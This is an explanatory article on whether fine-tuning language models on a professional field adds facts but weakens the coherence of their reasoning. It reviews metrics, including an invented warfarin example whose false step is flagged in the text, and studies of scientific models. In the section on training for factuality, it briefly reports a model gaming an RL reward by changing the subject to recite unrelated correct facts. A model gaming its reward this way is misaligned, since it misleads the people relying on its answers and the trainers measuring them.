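# Does fine-tuning a language model on a professional domain add facts at the cost of coherent reasoning?

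## What is the suspected trade-off?

Domain fine-tuning means further training a general-purpose language model on material from one field, such as medicine, law, finance or chemistry. Organisations use it because general models, which learn from a wide range of web pages, books and code, can do poorly on specialist work. They hope the extra training will add the missing knowledge without changing the model's other abilities.

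The suspected trade-off is that fine-tuning adds domain knowledge but makes a model's reasoning less coherent. Many models now write out a series of steps before they answer. A specialised model may include more drug names, statutes or mechanisms in those steps, while the steps fit together less well: one may contradict another, or the conclusion may not follow from them. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025), a UC Santa Cruz, Stanford and Tongji University study of medical and mathematical models, quantified this concern. It found that a common form of fine-tuning raised the factual accuracy of medical steps but lowered their Information Gain, a score for how much each step helps a second model predict the correct answer.

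The trade-off is plausible because recalling a fact and using it are different operations. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes them by how much a model has to transform information. Recalling that a drug blocks a certain enzyme takes almost no transformation, while working out what that means for a patient on two other medicines takes several steps. Fine-tuning could improve recall while leaving reasoning unchanged or making it worse.

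### How a model writes a chain of reasoning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which its example model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An early mistake therefore stays in the input, and later sentences may build on it.

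There are several ways to pick. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, which is why the same question can produce different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature, T, controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives token i a raw score zᵢ, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

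A low temperature (T) concentrates the probability on the top candidates, and a high T spreads it out. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service system with four possible actions, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The best-scoring action has a probability of 0.869 at T = 0.5, 0.637 at T = 1 and 0.453 at T = 2, so two independent runs would choose the same action about 76% of the time at T = 0.5 but only about 32% of the time at T = 2, even though the scores are the same. When a specialised model's reasoning seems less coherent, possible causes therefore include a change in T as well as a change in the scores from training.

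A reasoning chain, or chain of thought, is the sequence of steps a model writes before its answer. Researchers first obtained these chains by putting worked examples in the prompt, and later trained models to write them unprompted. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, point out that a single pass through the network allows only a fixed amount of computation, whereas a model that writes down a partial result can use it in later steps, and can take more steps on a harder problem. But the model generates these steps token by token, like any other text, and nothing in that process compares a later step with an earlier one. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) lists self-contradiction among the ordinary limitations of language models. General models can therefore be incoherent too, and the question is whether specialising makes this worse.

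### What the extra training does

Pretraining, a language model's first training, adjusts the weights, the network's learned numbers, to reduce the model's error in predicting the next token across an enormous body of text. Continued pretraining continues this process on unlabelled text from one field. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) describes it as a cheaper alternative to building a specialist model from scratch, and *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) cites applications in law and traditional Chinese medicine.

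Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses examples instead: a prompt together with the response that the trainers want. The objective is again next-token prediction, though Xu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward large reasoning models*, note that the error usually counts only over the response and not over the question. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training minimises

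−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The example response may or may not include written reasoning. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, used both kinds. One of their datasets, MedCalc, pairs about 10,000 short patient notes with questions, such as the patient's score on a stroke-risk scale, and includes worked reasoning for each answer. With a second dataset, of shopping queries and products, they trained some models on reasoning plus a label and others on the label alone. The training loss is a sum over tokens, with no separate term for whether one step supports the next, so a model can lower it by getting the drug names right, getting the inferences right, or matching the writing style of the examples.

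In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on its own attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, which Lambert (2025) treats as separate branches of post-training in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The automatic check matters more for reasoning. In the version *Hybrid-LoRA* (2026) describes, a program assigns a reward to each attempt at a problem, and training maximises the average reward. Usually the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so an attempt that reaches the right answer through a bad step gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

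LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can do any of this training while adjusting far fewer numbers. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with thin matrices of width 16 adjusts about 131,000. This restricts how much training can change the model.

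### One question, two answers

The following case and both models' answers are invented. A 72-year-old man takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. He has a urinary infection, and his doctor's colleague proposes the antibiotic combination trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. The doctor asks a general model and a specialised one what to do about the warfarin.

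| Step | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warfarin slows clotting, and some antibiotics strengthen its effect. | Warfarin inhibits vitamin K epoxide reductase, which lowers the active clotting factors II, VII, IX and X. |
| 2 | Trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is one of them, so his risk of bleeding would rise. | Sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9, the liver enzyme that breaks down the more potent form of warfarin, so warfarin accumulates. |
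| 3 | Another antibiotic may avoid the problem; failing that, he needs early blood tests. | Rifampicin induces CYP2C9, which lowers warfarin levels. |
| 4 | | Because sulfamethoxazole speeds the clearance of warfarin, his blood will clot faster. |
| 5 | | The usual target INR, the standard clotting measure, is 2 to 3 in atrial fibrillation. |
| Answer | Choose another antibiotic, or test his clotting within days and lower the warfarin dose if necessary. | Lower the warfarin dose and test his clotting within days. |

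Factual richness is the amount of specific domain content in a reasoning chain or answer, whether or not that content is true. The specialised answer is richer because it includes two enzymes, four clotting factors, an extra drug and a target range.

Factual correctness is the share of that content which agrees with a trusted source. If each step counts as one claim, the general model gets three out of three right and the specialised model gets four out of five, because step 4 is false. The specialised chain has more correct claims, but a smaller share of its claims are correct, which is reason enough to treat richness and correctness separately.

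Logical coherence is the degree to which each step follows from the earlier ones, contradicts none of them and leads to the conclusion. In step 2 the antibiotic makes warfarin accumulate, but in step 4 it clears warfarin away, which would call for a higher dose, not the lower one the answer recommends. The contradiction also makes the answer less correct, because the two steps cannot both be true. But an answer can have either quality without the other. If steps 2 and 4 were removed, every remaining statement would be true, but none would support lowering the dose. If step 2 were instead rewritten to agree with step 4 and the answer changed to "raise the dose", the reasoning would be coherent but wrong, and the higher dose could make the patient bleed.

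Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, divide logical coherence into narrower criteria. They call a step valid if the earlier steps entail it, or at least do not contradict it, and coherent if everything it relies on has already appeared. A step that adds 42 to 16 is incoherent if no earlier step introduced the 42. They use "utility" for whether a step contributes to reaching the right answer. Their "coherence" is therefore only one part of logical coherence in the wider sense.

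Faithfulness is the degree to which the written chain determines the answer, and it can't be judged just by reading the chain. The specialised model's answer was acceptable despite step 4, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that step 4 played no part in producing it. Nwadike and colleagues describe a simple test, which is to change a step that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes. One could rewrite step 2 so that the antibiotic doesn't affect warfarin, remove step 4, and let the model finish from there. If it still lowers the dose, the chain is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. Lee and Hockenmaier report that many researchers instead use "faithfulness" to mean logical consistency with the question and the previous steps, which is much closer to coherence.

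A model is consistent across samples if it gives compatible answers when asked the same question repeatedly, even if the wording or the chain of reasoning differs. If the doctor asked twenty times and got "lower the dose" fourteen times and "raise the dose" six times, the model would be inconsistent even if each chain were coherent. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) likewise lists conflict between different reasoning paths separately from "snowball errors", in which an early mistake grows along a single path.

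### Why a professional needs both

The general answer is sound but gives the doctor no mechanism to check, so it would be of little help with an unusual drug for which the mechanism is the only guide. The specialised answer offers plenty to look up, but the doctor cannot tell which account of the antibiotic the advice rests on, and another time the dose might be based on the false one. A lawyer has the same problem with a memo that cites five genuine cases, none of which supports its conclusion. Nwadike and colleagues observe that a bad step can do harm even when the answer is correct, if the steps are later used in teaching, debugging or automated tools.

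Specialist work also depends on general abilities. *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training* (2026) describes a financial assistant that meets an unfamiliar instruction, a medical answer that depends on ordinary reading comprehension, and a legal response that needs general reasoning before it reaches the legal point. Detail is easy to see in an answer, but finding the clash between steps 2 and 4 takes a careful reader who already knows some of the pharmacology. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, advises engineers to check factual accuracy separately from whether an answer sounds helpful. The links between the steps also need a separate check.

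### What would count as a trade-off

For there to be a trade-off, fine-tuning must improve a model's knowledge of domain facts, and that improvement must cause its reasoning to become less coherent. Testing this requires comparing the same base model before and after fine-tuning, with the same questions and the same temperature. Comparing a hospital's specialised model with an unrelated chatbot would not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the two would also differ in size, pretraining and much else.

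There would be no trade-off if fine-tuning changed factual knowledge and coherence in the same direction. Both might improve, for instance because a model that has learned what the enzyme CYP2C9 does can derive a conclusion it previously guessed, or both might get worse if the training data is poor.

Fine-tuning could increase richness and reduce coherence without one change causing the other. Suppose the hospital trains its model on answers by busy specialists who state the facts and skip the inferences. The model learns the facts but also learns to skip inferences, so richness rises and coherence falls. The same facts with the inferences written out might have improved both. The training settings could also be to blame. Lin and colleagues raise this doubt about a related claim, that domain SFT damages general abilities. They ask how much of the damage comes from too large a learning rate,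 the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights.

Separating the effect of new domain facts from that of disjointed training text requires an experiment that varies each independently. A researcher could train four copies of one base model on reasoning chains, one for each combination of new facts or no new facts and connected or disjointed steps. If coherence drops whenever the chains contain new facts, even when the steps are well connected, the facts are probably the cause. If it drops only when the steps are disjointed, with or without new facts, the disjointed writing is probably the cause.

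Length complicates even this design, because longer chains have more pairs of steps that could contradict each other. Three steps form three pairs, and five steps form ten. If every pair had an independent 2% chance of conflict (an invented figure), about 6% of three-step chains and 18% of five-step chains would contain a contradiction, even if the model connected any two statements equally well in both. Whether to call that a trade-off is partly a matter of taste. The added facts would cause the extra contradictions, but only by making the chain longer, and five steps of generalities would carry the same risk.

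## How can the facts in a reasoning chain be measured separately from its logic?

A model can get a question wrong because it has a fact wrong or because it reasons badly from correct facts, and the accuracy of the final answer doesn't show which happened. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* therefore gives each chain in its medical experiments two scores. Knowledge Index is the share of steps whose facts agree with a reference source. The other score is Information Gain, which the study treats as a measure of reasoning quality.

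### Knowledge Index

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, splits the chain into steps, extracts the medical fact in each one and writes a search query for it. The fact counts as correct if medical textbooks support it. For a chain of n steps, where cᵢ is 1 if step i passes this check and 0 if it fails,

Knowledge Index = (1/n) Σᵢ cᵢ

This measures factual correctness, counting each step as one claim, so the specialised warfarin chain scores 0.8 and the general one 1.0. A model can raise its score by making fewer or safer claims, so measuring factual richness would also require counting the claims.

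Some steps, such as "now compare the two options", contain no medical fact, and for these GPT-4o writes "None" instead of a query. How the average treats these steps can change the score considerably. A chain with three correct facts and two linking steps scores 1.0 if the linking steps are left out, but 0.6 if they count as failures. Counting them as failures would lower the score of a model that spells out its inferences and make one that only recites facts look better informed.

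A single pass-or-fail score is also crude for a step that contains several facts. Step 1 of the specialised chain names an enzyme and four clotting factors, so one factor could be wrong and the step would still be mostly correct. Textbooks have gaps too, so they may not support a true statement about a new drug.

### Information Gain

The scorer for Information Gain is Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that has had none of the fine-tuning under study. It reads the question, and the software computes its perplexity on the correct answer. The software then adds the chain one step at a time and recomputes the perplexity after each addition. For an answer made of tokens a₁ to aₘ,

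perplexity = exp(−(1/m) Σⱼ log p(aⱼ | question, steps so far, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁))

If the correct answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, its perplexity is one divided by the probability the scorer gives it. A perplexity of 3.0 means a probability of 33%, and 1.4 means 71%. The minimum is 1, which means a probability of 100%.

Let P₀ be the perplexity before any reasoning and Pᵢ the perplexity after step i. Then

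Information Gain = (1/n) Σᵢ (Pᵢ₋₁ − Pᵢ)

A step that makes the correct answer more predictable adds to the sum, and a step that makes it less predictable subtracts from it.

Fine-tuning can change how confident a model is in its own answers, and using a separate model, Qwen2.5-7B, as the scorer keeps that change out of the comparison. However, the score then depends on what Qwen2.5-7B learned in training. If a step names an enzyme that rarely appeared in the scorer's training data, its perplexity may barely change, even though a pharmacologist would find the step decisive.

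Measuring the scorer's certainty instead requires no answer key, but certainty can rise as a chain moves away from the truth. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) proves this with a two-answer example. The model starts at 50% for each answer, and its first step takes the correct one to either 90% or 10%, with equal chances. The model becomes more certain in both cases, yet the log-probability of the correct answer falls by about 0.51 on average. Information Gain avoids this error because it uses the correct answer.

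### What the formula implies

The intermediate perplexities cancel. Written out for four steps, the sum is

(P₀ − P₁) + (P₁ − P₂) + (P₂ − P₃) + (P₃ − P₄) = P₀ − P₄

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For any number of steps,

Information Gain = (P₀ − Pₙ) / n

Information Gain depends only on the starting perplexity, the final perplexity and the number of steps. If perplexity falls from 3.0 to 1.4, Information Gain is 1.6/4 = 0.4 over four steps and 1.6/8 = 0.2 over eight, so the longer chain scores half as much for the same total fall. The perplexities in between don't affect the score. A chain that progresses steadily through perplexities of 3.0, 2.6, 2.2, 1.8 and 1.4 scores 0.4, and so does a chain with a badly misleading second step, whose perplexities are 3.0, 2.0, 3.8, 2.2 and 1.4. Finding the misleading step requires the change in perplexity at each step.

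To see what this means for coherence, suppose that the specialised model's five steps in the warfarin chain lower the scorer's perplexity from 3.0 to 1.5 (invented figures), and that none of the edits below changes the final value.

| Version of the specialised chain | Steps | Knowledge Index | Information Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Without step 4, which is false and contradicts step 2 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.375 |
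| Without step 5, which is true but unused | 4 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| With five more true but irrelevant facts | 10 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

Removing the contradiction raises Information Gain by the same amount as removing a harmless remark about the target INR. In practice, a contradiction may lower the probability the scorer assigns to the correct answer, which would lower the score indirectly. But the calculation doesn't compare one step with another, so the method can't detect a contradiction directly.

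In the last row, padding the chain with true but irrelevant facts raises Knowledge Index and halves Information Gain, although the inferences are unchanged. A fine-tuned model that only adds textbook facts could therefore appear to have gained knowledge and lost reasoning ability, even if it reasons as well as before. To rule this out, a study would have to report the number of steps and the total fall in perplexity alongside the average per step.

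Information Gain also mixes coherence with correctness. A coherent chain that leads from a false premise to the wrong conclusion, such as "raise the dose," will probably make the correct answer less predictable and so score badly. A chain of unconnected remarks that ends "so the answer is B" can score well if B is correct, because the last sentence states the answer.

The average gain in perplexity can also mislead, because perplexity can't fall below 1 but can rise without limit. Suppose ten one-step chains all start at a perplexity of 2, which means the correct answer has a probability of 50%. Nine chains raise that probability to 90%, for a gain of about 0.89 each, and one lowers it to 10%, for a loss of 8. The average gain is zero, even though nine of the ten chains helped. Because a few very bad chains can account for a low average, the spread of scores would be worth publishing with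 the mean.

### Ways to take length out

The later *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which evaluates models that reason about sound recordings, also measures the fall in perplexity, but over two fixed parts of each response. Its formula therefore no longer includes the number of sentences. Each part scores 1/(1 + e^ΔP), where ΔP is the perplexity after that part minus the perplexity before it, and the final score is the average of the two. However, a part that leaves perplexity unchanged still scores 0.5 rather than 0.

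Extra text can also shift a model's probabilities even if it contains nothing useful, and dividing by a fixed number does not remove this effect. *IG-Search* (2026) addresses the problem in models that look up documents as they reason. It compares the retrieved documents with ones the model retrieved for other, randomly chosen questions, so that the texts have similar lengths. An empty space would differ in length and change the position of everything that follows. The same control would work for reasoning chains: replace a step with one from an unrelated question and measure how much less predictable the correct answer becomes. *IG-Search* also uses log-probabilities, which reduces the weight of the extreme values that raw perplexity produces.

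Neither repair distinguishes long chains that repeat themselves from those that need every step. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) tries to separate them by measuring whether steps contribute new, shared or complementary information about the answer. Two steps share information if the second mostly repeats the first. They are complementary if they are informative only in combination. For example, neither "Sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9" nor "CYP2C9 breaks down warfarin" shows on its own that warfarin will accumulate, but together they do. Complementary information is closer to what an inference uses than a fall in perplexity is. However, the method estimates these quantities from simplified numerical representations of the steps. It also still measures how the steps relate to the answer, so a valid inference from a false premise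 would remain hard to recognise.

### ROSCOE and similarity scores

The older alternative is ROSCOE, a set of automatic scores for reasoning that Golovneva and colleagues published in 2023. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* applied it to the base, SFT and RL versions of its models, and the averages were nearly identical, all between 0.781 and 0.782. This supports the study's case for a new measure, but the comparison covers only two ROSCOE scores, both of which measure how similar the steps are to the question.

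A step's similarity to the question is a poor guide to its logic. Steps 2 and 4 of the warfarin chain mention the same antibiotic, anticoagulant and patient, and differ mainly in whether warfarin leaves the body more slowly or faster, so both would closely resemble the question. Three models answering questions about the same patients will tend to use much the same vocabulary, so nearly identical similarity scores don't show whether their reasoning is equally good.

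### LogicScore

LogicScore, a method from 2026, examines the links between statements more directly. It is designed for long answers that cite documents, and was used to test more than 20 models on questions that require facts from several documents. A language model rewrites each answer as a Horn rule, in which several premises jointly imply one conclusion. The method then works backwards from the answer towards the question.

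It reports three qualities. Completeness is whether the statements form an unbroken path from the subject of the question to the correct answer. Determinateness is whether a model that reads only the question and the long answer reaches the same short answer as the original model. The third is freedom from redundancy, where a statement is redundant if removing it would leave the path intact. This quality is called Conciseness in one version of the work and Essentiality in another.

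Measuring completeness can reveal a missing step in a reasoning chain even when every statement has a citation and the final answer is correct. For example, when asked which record label a member of The Bruce Lee Band started, SelfCite, a model fine-tuned to cite its sources, stated that a person belongs to the band and that Mike Park runs Asian Man Records. It left out that Mike Park is that person, so its statements did not connect the band to the label.

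Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the most striking result, scoring 92.85% for precision and 35.11% for Essentiality. Precision here is the average relevance of the citations to the statements they accompany, so it measures support from the supplied documents, which could themselves be wrong. The low Essentiality score means that many statements were unnecessary, but unnecessary statements need not contradict anything. The gap therefore shows that well-sourced answers can contain a lot of padding, but it is weaker evidence of incoherence than its size suggests. Gemini's completeness score is more relevant to coherence. On MusiQue, one of the three question sets, it was about 59%, while determinateness was about 94%. The answers there usually pointed clearly to a conclusion but often lacked some of the links it required.

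A text can be determinate without being faithful, because it can imply an answer even if the model reached that answer some other way and wrote the text to fit.

When LogicScore measures completeness and determinateness, the model that wrote an answer usually assesses it as well. The fine-tuned models in the study could not produce the short answers that this requires, so another model, o4-mini, assessed their answers instead. A difference in scores between general and fine-tuned models may therefore partly reflect the change of judge.

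### Separate axes and supplied facts

Researchers at the University of Bologna have applied the same separation to law. Their test for Italian asylum cases measures truthfulness and soundness of reasoning separately. A model could describe conditions in the applicant's country accurately but draw a conclusion about the applicant that those conditions don't support. It could also reason soundly from an outdated account of the country. A single grade would be inadequate because the first error calls for better reasoning and the second for better information.

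Another approach is to supply the facts and test whether the model can reason from them. In *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs* (2025), one model answers a scientific question and writes out its reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 extracts the pieces of knowledge from that text, and the researchers add them to the question before giving it to the model under test. If the tested model now succeeds, it probably lacked the facts before. If it still fails, the problem is more likely its reasoning. The separation depends on what the extractor counts as a fact. If it extracts "sulfamethoxazole makes warfarin accumulate" rather than "sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9", the tested model is given most of the reasoning along with the facts.

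This experiment measures whether a model can use facts to get the right answer. The coherence of its reasoning chain and the compatibility of its answers to repeated questions need separate measurements. For compatibility, researchers can measure entropy over contradictory answers.

### What a direct measure of coherence would need

A direct measure of the logic would have to examine the links between steps. For each step, the evaluator would identify the earlier statements it relies on and ask whether the step would follow if they were true. The evaluator would also compare distant steps, since contradictions can occur between steps that aren't adjacent, and check that the conclusion still follows without any sentence that only announces the answer. Because longer chains have more pairs of steps, the results should include both the share of pairs that contradict each other and the share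 of chains with at least one contradiction.

The measure should also respond correctly to deliberate edits. Rewriting step 2 and the answer of the warfarin chain to agree with the false step 4 should raise the coherence score and lower the factual one. Information Gain would probably fall as well, because the edited chain points away from the correct answer. Deleting a necessary link from an otherwise correct chain should lower the coherence score and leave the factual score nearly unchanged. A measure that passes both tests separates factual accuracy from coherence, which Knowledge Index and Information Gain do not do.

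Formal software can check the logic when the steps are equations. Clinical and legal reasoning is harder to check, because many inferences only make a conclusion more likely and depend on knowledge that nobody writes down. A person or model has to decide whether each of these inferences is acceptable.

### How far models agree with experts

An automated judge seems to agree best with people when it has a narrow question to answer. On 100 answers annotated by people, LogicScore's redundancy scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the human ones. Of the answers that either the people or the software passed for completeness, both passed 94%. For determinateness, the figure was 92%. These figures are high, but the questions concern matters such as record labels and neighbouring counties, where following the links takes no professional training.

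Fertility specialists and GPT-4o agreed much less in *Reliability of Large Language Model Generated Clinical Reasoning in Assisted Reproductive Technology* (2026), by Liu, Long and colleagues. DeepSeek-R1 wrote three reasoning chains for each of 200 patients: one without examples, one with five randomly chosen examples, and one with six examples that doctors had selected for depth and variety. The prompt always included the treatment plan that human experts had chosen, and the model only had to explain it. This helps in measuring coherence, because differences in the final answer could not affect the ratings.

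Two specialists, each with more than ten years' experience, rated the chains from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them. GPT-4o also rated the chains, using the same criteria.

| Examples in the prompt | Coherence and clarity, specialists | Coherence and clarity, GPT-4o | Clinical accuracy, specialists | Clinical accuracy, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.18 | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.96 |
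| Random | 4.31 | 4.00 | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| Selected | 4.56 | 4.00 | 4.18 | 3.98 |

The specialists clearly preferred the chains written with selected examples, while GPT-4o gave nearly every chain a 4 for coherence. In one case, a couple needed genetic testing of their embryos, which requires injecting a single sperm into each egg to avoid contamination by other DNA. In the chains written without examples or with random ones, the conclusion was that ordinary fertilisation would do because the man's sperm was normal. That inference seems sensible to anyone who doesn't know what the genetic test requires.

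The specialists' ratings are also an imperfect standard. They were within one point of each other in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the prompt and criterion, but most ratings were 4 or 5, so this level of agreement was easy to reach. Their coherence and accuracy scores also rose together. The selected examples may have improved both qualities, or an expert who notices a clinical error may mark down the logic as well.

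Model judges can also be wrong in a consistent direction. *LUCID* (2026) compared the share of reasoning steps that GPT-5-mini accepted as correct with the true share. GPT-5-mini's figure was about 7 to 10 percentage points too low for steps of up to 200 characters. It was about 30 points too low for longer steps, partly because long steps tend to come late in a chain, where GPT-5-mini was also too strict. The largest error, almost 44 points, was for steps near the end that only restated something. If fine-tuning makes a model write longer steps, a judge with this bias would rate its reasoning lower even if every inference were as sound as before.

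## Does fine-tuning add correct facts, and can the model reason with them?

Fine-tuning can teach a model individual facts. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Reframing ontology fact acquisition during large language model fine-tuning*, trained a general model, Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, on the official codes for biomedical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. The model gave the right code for 1.1% of 800 terms from a catalogue of disease features before training, and for 71.9% after twenty passes through the training data. On a second catalogue, of gene functions, its accuracy reached 62% for codes in the training data but rose only from about 6% to 11% for codes the researchers had held back.

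The model could sometimes produce some of these facts before training, when the researchers asked for each code 50 times at a high temperature. Disease codes that came up correctly at least once took an average of 2.9 passes to learn, against 11.4 for those that never did. Training also made the model less reliable on facts it already knew. Of 44 gene codes it knew at the start, it got 24 wrong at one or more later checkpoints, and most of those 24 had been left out of the training data.

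Recalling a code takes no reasoning, and there is only one right answer. A doctor or engineer usually wants several sentences of explanation, so the model must also select which facts to state.

### Scientific models against their general bases

*Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of writing with SciFactCheck, a set of 2,500 prompts. It covers 500 concepts in each of five fields: engineering, life sciences, physical sciences and mathematics, social and behavioural sciences, and arts and humanities. Most of the concepts come from survey papers with more than 100 citations, and those in the humanities come from an online encyclopedia of philosophy. Each of 18 models wrote a 200-word paragraph about every concept and then listed references. Seven were scientific models, and the researchers compared each with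 the general model it started from.

Two measures of support use a language model to split the paragraph into separate claims and check each one, the first against the original survey paper and the second against Google results. A third score, for citations, depends on how many of the listed references exist, but not on whether they support the paragraph.

The scientific models did worse as a group than the general models. Their median score was 0.632 against 0.667 for survey support, 0.600 against 0.647 for web support, and 0 against 0.182 for citations. All these differences are statistically significant, but with 2,500 paragraphs per model even a small difference would be. The gaps in survey and web support are small, at about 0.15 standard deviations.

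The averages for each pair vary more:

| General model → scientific model | Survey support | Web support | Valid citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B → SciLitLLM | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.594 → 0.549 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5-14B → SciLitLLM | 0.667 → 0.604 | not tested | 0.323 → 0.278 |
| Qwen3-8B → S1-Base | 0.671 → 0.605 | not tested | 0.274 → 0.164 |
| Qwen3-32B → S1-Base | 0.660 → 0.608 | not tested | 0.373 → 0.231 |
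| Llama-3.1-8B → OpenScholar | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.604 → 0.629 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
| Tulu-2-7B → SciTulu | 0.627 → 0.632 | not tested | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| Tulu-2-70B → SciTulu | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.662 → 0.653 | 0.300 → 0.177 |

Citations got worse in every pair. Survey support fell clearly for SciLitLLM and S1-Base, fell slightly for OpenScholar and barely changed for SciTulu. OpenScholar's web support went up, which Abu Ahmad and colleagues attribute to its being designed to look up papers as it writes. If they are right, the improvement is weak evidence of what the model learned in training.

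SciLitLLM and S1-Base are also the two families that had continued pretraining on scientific papers or textbooks. SciTulu and OpenScholar used only SFT, largely on tasks such as answering questions about a paper. So the models trained on the most scientific text lost the most support. This is only weak evidence, because there are just four families and they differ in many other ways.

The survey measure is also weak. Two people with a degree in each field judged 958 claims, all written by two commercial models rather than the scientific ones. The two judges agreed on 72% of claims. The web check agreed with people on 69% and the survey check on 61%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for the web check and 0.05 for the survey check. Random errors would largely cancel out over 2,500 paragraphs, but a bias would not. For example, the survey check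 could be biased against a specialised model that mentions true details a single survey leaves out.

The web check is the better of the two checks, but it also has flaws. The judges saw the same search results as the software, which probably raised their agreement with it, and the most common source for the humanities was Facebook. The researchers could run the check on only three pairs. The score fell in one, rose in another and hardly changed in the third, so the evidence of a general decline is much weaker than the group averages suggest.

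### Sounding certain

SciFactCheck also measures certainty in two ways. A separate program rates how certain the wording sounds, from 1 to 6. Internal certainty is the average log-probability the model gave to the tokens it wrote, where a value closer to zero means more certain. The scientific models' wording sounded more certain (median 4.869 against 4.837), but their internal certainty was lower (median −0.154 against −0.125). Abu Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these models have picked up the assertive style of scientific papers without the knowledge to back it up.

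This would matter a great deal to a reader who can't check the facts, but the individual pairs give it little support. Only two of the seven scientific models, S1-Base-8B and SciTulu-7B, show more certain wording and lower internal certainty than their partners. In three pairs, internal certainty rose. The group comparison also includes two Llama 2 chat models that have no scientific partner in the pairs, and both are among the three most certain models. Averaged over models, the gap in internal certainty is about 0.031 with those two and 0.013 without them. The difference in wording is 0.03 points on a six-point scale, which a reader probably wouldn't notice.

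### Training aimed at the facts

An older experiment had a much better result. *KnowTuning* (Lyu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 models on medical questions and answers from the websites of the US National Institutes of Health. In the first stage, a language model splits each training answer into single facts, and the researchers write extra questions and answers about the facts with the highest perplexity for the model being trained. In the second stage, the model trains on pairs of answers and learns to prefer a good answer to one deliberately damaged by deleting facts, making them false or shuffling their order.

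GPT-3.5 then counted the facts in each answer and marked them against the reference answer. For the smaller model, with 7 billion weights, the averages per medical answer were:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 6.54 | 3.42 | 65.7% |
| SFT | 16.11 | 1.73 | 90.3% |
| FactTune, which prefers answers with a higher share of correct facts | 12.83 | 0.83 | 93.9% |
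| KnowTuning | 18.04 | 0.98 | 94.9% |

Ordinary SFT more than doubled the number of correct facts and halved the errors. Some of that gain came from learning what an answer looks like, because the starting model had only been pretrained and had never learned to answer questions. SciFactCheck's general models already had that skill. The marking also favoured answers that covered the same material as the institutes' own pages, which SFT on those pages teaches a model to do. The comparison between SFT and KnowTuning is fairer because both started from the same model and the same questions, and KnowTuning did better on all three counts.

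The shuffled answers teach something about order, such as saying what an apple is before saying where apple trees grow, which makes an explanation easier to follow. They were meant to teach logic, but none of the damaged answers contained a conclusion that didn't follow from its premises.

FactTune made fewer errors than SFT but also gave about three fewer correct facts per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, explain that a model can raise its share of correct facts simply by stating fewer of them. Their RL method therefore rewards three things at once. For an answer with T claims, of which F have support on the web, the reward is

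F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μb

The first term is roughly the share of claims that are supported, and the second grows with the number of supported claims. In the third term, b is 1 if a language model rates the answer above one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count. The third term is needed because a model can raise the first two by changing the subject. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model called him an immigration attorney and then recited correct facts about immigration law.

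With all three terms, the share of supported claims rose by 23.1 percentage points on average across six question sets, and the answers contained 23% more supported facts. The questions were general rather than professional. The fact-checking covered only the final answer, so a false statement in the reasoning chain was penalized only if it carried over into that answer.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise rewards both coverage and truth. Its reward relies on what the original model already gets right, so it brings out existing knowledge more than it adds new facts. This fits the biomedical code results, where the model learned codes fastest when it already had partial knowledge of them.

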